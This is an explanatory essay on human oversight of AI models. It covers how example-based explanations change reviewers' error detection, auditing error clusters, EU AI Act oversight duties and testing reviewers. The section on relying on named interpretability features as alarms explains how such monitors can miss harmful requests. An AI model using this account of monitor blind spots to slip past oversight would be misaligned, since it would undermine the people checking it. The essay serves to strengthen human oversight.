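A user who misjudges a chatbot may lose only some time, but when a model reads brain scans or screens job applicants, its mistakes can harm other people. Organizations therefore appoint someone to watch the model and step in when necessary. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. Overseers need enough understanding to see when they should act and enough control to do so, because without both they are responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

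Examples can provide some of that understanding. What an overseer has to infer from them, and what a wrong inference costs, depends on the task:

| Oversight task | What the overseer must infer | Cost if the inferred concept is too broad | Cost if it is too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving or overriding single decisions | Which cases the model gets right | The overseer approves errors | The overseer rejects correct decisions |
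| Auditing a model before use | Which inputs make it fail | Developers restrict or retrain the model where it works well | The flaw remains outside the group the auditor described |
| Relying on a named feature as a warning | Which inputs activate the feature | Silence looks like safety | Harmless inputs that activate the feature look dangerous |

### Approving or overriding single decisions

A radiologist who knows what a haemorrhage looks like can reject a wrong reading without knowing how the model produced it. The reviewer's difficulty is that errors are rare in any model good enough to use. Imagine 1,000 decisions with 50 errors, and reviewers who perform as people did in Yang and colleagues' test of Bayesian Teaching. If we count each prediction that the classifier would be wrong as a flag, the results are:

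| | No explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged, out of 50 | 16 | 22 |
| Correct decisions flagged, out of 950 | 140 | 200 |
| Share of flags that are right | 10.4% | 9.9% |

With explanations, people would catch about six more errors and raise about 60 more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if missing an error is more than about eleven times as harmful as a false alarm. It probably is when the error is a missed haemorrhage and the false alarm leads to a second look at a scan.

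The calculation shows how the rarity of errors affects a review, but it does not estimate how well real reviewers would do. Yang and colleagues asked people to predict labels they had not seen, whereas a reviewer sees the output and would notice at once that "flagpole" is the wrong label for a barn. Two thirds of the study's trials were classifier errors, compared with one in twenty in the calculation. The improvement on errors came from saliency maps, not from examples.

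Catching more errors can reflect better judgement or just a greater readiness to flag. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called *d′*:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

*H* is the share of errors that a person flags, *F* is the share of correct decisions they flag, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Someone who flags errors and correct decisions equally often has a *d′* of 0. Calculated from the group averages, *d′* is 0.60 without explanations and 0.65 with them, so the explanations mainly made people more willing to flag decisions, correct or not.

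Better examples can do more than that. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, asked 60 lay people whether a classifier had identified birds correctly. One group saw five pictures of the species the classifier had named. The other group saw one picture of each of the five species the classifier considered most probable, so most of those pictures showed a plausible but wrong species.

| Examples shown | Errors rejected | Correct answers accepted | *d′* |
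|---|---|---|---|
| Five of the named species | 22.3% | 91.0% | 0.58 |
| One from each of five likely species | 49.3% | 79.8% | 0.82 |

People who saw rival species were better at telling errors from correct answers, and also more suspicious in general. In the 1,000 decisions, they would catch 25 errors instead of 11, but raise 192 false alarms instead of 86. Just over 11% of flags would be correct in either case.

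Showing people rival species raised their overall accuracy from 55% to 65% in a test where the classifier had misidentified half of the photographs. On the full set of test photographs, the classifier was right 89% of the time. If people caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates on that set, showing rival species would lower their accuracy from about 83% to 76%, and accepting every answer would be more accurate than either. Showing rival species would still be the better choice where a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

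Nearest neighbours without such contrasts can make it harder for people to reject a model's errors. In a bird-identification experiment in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022), people shown nearest neighbours rejected only 33% of wrong predictions, the lowest rate of any group. Explanations that showed which parts of two birds matched helped people reject more wrong predictions, but also led them to reject more correct ones.

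Sending reviewers only the cases in which the model has low confidence could save effort, but showing them the model's answers may not help them catch its errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that, on 122 low-confidence questions, seeing the model's two leading answers made people much more accurate when the model was right but gave no meaningful gain when it was wrong. Reviewers may therefore do better if they record their own answer before seeing the model's, though this experiment did not test that.

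### Auditing a model before use

An auditor's mistake can affect every decision the model later makes. An auditor who looks at groups of errors might conclude that a self-driving car's detector misses stop signs in snow. Johnson and colleagues point out that the company might then collect more photographs from snowy regions or delay its launch there. If snow makes no difference, that effort is wasted, and retraining could make the detector worse elsewhere. If the real problem is poor visibility of any kind, the company may launch in foggy regions without fixing it.

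Participants found groups of errors from the two algorithms easier to describe than random ones, but only 51% of the descriptions that Johnson and colleagues could test were correct, so a description that comes easily may still be wrong. Auditors may also overlook a flaw that is visible in every example, since Müller and Klausing's participants were largely indifferent to repeated backgrounds.

An auditor should therefore treat a pattern as a hypothesis and test it on new inputs before anyone acts on it. Disagreement between auditors can be useful. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could discuss several explanations of the same group of errors. If the members first write down their ideas separately, the team will probably have more hypotheses to test.

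### Relying on a named feature

Researchers might look at the texts that activate a feature, name it "harmful requests", and have software alert an overseer whenever the feature is active. Developers have begun to use features in related ways. The AI company Anthropic experimented with sparse autoencoder features when it assessed the alignment of its language model Claude Opus 4.6. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that it monitored internal activations at large scale on transcripts from reinforcement learning.

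If a feature responds only to requests about weapons but its name also covers fraud, the name is too broad, and overseers will be wrongly reassured when the feature doesn't activate on a request about fraud. If it responds to any mention of weapons but is named "requests for weapon instructions", the name is too narrow, and a history essay that mentions weapons will look like an attempt to build a bomb.

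Even a feature with the right general subject can miss many cases. Suppose that 1% of requests are harmful, and that the feature is active on half of those and on 1% of harmless requests. When it is silent, the probability that the request is harmful is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.99} \approx 0.005$$

When the feature is inactive, the risk that a request is harmful falls only from 1% to 0.5%. If the feature were active on 95% of harmful requests, the risk when it is inactive would be 0.05%.

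An overseer cannot tell these two features apart by looking at their activating examples. Tian and colleagues found that some features with clear examples were inactive on at least half of the similar texts they tried. Across all the features they tested, the automated interpretability score had a correlation of only 0.24 with sensitivity. Examples can suggest a name for a feature, but before using the feature as an alarm, an organization should run it on requests that people have already labelled as harmful or harmless. This lets the organization measure how many harmful requests the feature misses and how often it gives a false alarm.

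### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets the requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a form that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand their relevant capacities and limitations, interpret their output correctly, detect anomalies, override an output and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

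The European Commission's *Article 26* page states that organizations using high-risk AI systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit. The National Law Review reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved that date to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery.

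Article 14 does not prescribe any type of explanation. It mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available", which could include examples. People without technical training grasp examples easily, as Jin and colleagues' interviews showed. Overseers can also learn from examples what an unfamiliar category looks like, as participants probably did in Yang and colleagues' experiment and in Ford and Keane's.

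A hospital could therefore show new reviewers past scans that the model read correctly and others that it misread, including kinds of scan they seldom see. This would give them some idea of what the model can and can't do. Examples could also help them interpret an output such as "haemorrhage probability 0.8" if the hospital showed a representative set of past scans with that score and their final diagnoses. Similar information helped participants in Chen and colleagues' study.

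Automation bias is a harder problem, because examples can make a wrong answer more convincing. Knowing about the bias may not be enough to prevent it. Yang and colleagues warned their participants that the robot sometimes made mistakes, but they still tended to expect it to answer correctly.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the organization acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A second reviewer helps most when the two make different mistakes. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, people who saw pictures of only the species the classifier named accepted 78% of its errors. If two such reviewers judged independently, both would accept about 60% of errors. But if the same pictures misled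 them both, the figure would be closer to 78%.

Article 14 does not specify how well overseers must perform. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of showing compliance. An organization could complete a checklist, confirming for instance that it has trained its overseers and warned them about automation bias. Or it could have them monitor a system for a set period and measure whether they notice and correctly override bad outputs.

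A checklist is easy to use, but an organization could satisfy every item and still have overseers who miss most errors. Testing the overseers measures this directly, but it requires expertise, and the results may not apply in another setting. Langer and colleagues suggest adding a test when a checklist leaves doubt. They also warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant. When they wrote in 2025, standards bodies were still developing guidance.

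### Checking what reviewers have understood

Reviewers need to know how a method selected the examples they see. The description "the nine images out of 50,000 that activate this feature most" is more useful than "images that activate this feature". Explicit instructions of this kind worked in Hayes and colleagues' experiments on animals and rocks, but the benefit for AI explanations is an inference.

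The case for including near misses is stronger, at least for single decisions, because Nguyen and colleagues tested something very similar with people. An organization that adopts them should expect more false alarms. For internal features, it could show inputs that activate the feature weakly and similar inputs that don't activate it. Low-activation examples improved the predictions of the language model that Gu and colleagues tested, but it is only an inference that they would help human reviewers as much.

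The organization can then test reviewers on cases they have not seen. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that such a test must measure both how many errors people catch and how often they leave correct output alone. If the test measured only errors caught, a reviewer could get full marks by rejecting everything.

A random sample of the model's decisions would make a poor test because it would contain too few errors. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, 100 decisions will contain about five errors, so catching one more would raise a reviewer's score by 20 percentage points. The organization would do better to include many more errors, then recalculate the results for the real error rate, as in the 1,000 decisions above. However, seeing so many errors may make reviewers more suspicious than usual. The organization could check for this by occasionally adding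 old cases with known errors to the reviewers' normal workload.

Test scores should also be compared with a measured chance level, because people can sometimes find the right answer by elimination, as Colin and colleagues showed. An organization could give a comparable group the same test with uninformative examples. The difference in scores would show how much reviewers had learned from the real examples. Experiments provide good evidence that the nominal chance level can be wrong, but it is still an assumption that people who do well on such a test will be better overseers.

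Average scores can hide large differences between reviewers. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, people who saw full explanations varied more in how well they predicted the classifier than people who saw none. An organization should look at each reviewer's results, since examples that help most reviewers may mislead a few.

Recording confidence with each answer can help show what has gone wrong. Colin and colleagues use it to distinguish ambiguous examples, which leave people unsure and in disagreement, from misleading ones, which leave them confident in a wrong description. Misleading examples are more dangerous in practice, because a reviewer who feels sure has no reason to ask for help.

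Confidence predicted accuracy better in some experiments than in others, so an organization should measure how well reviewers' confidence predicts their accuracy on its own cases before it lets confident reviewers skip a second check.

Langer and colleagues do not specify how often an organization should repeat its tests, but they mention system updates and staff changes as possible occasions. Updates are a particular concern with example-based explanations because a new version of the model may respond to different properties while reviewers keep applying the concept they learned from the old examples.
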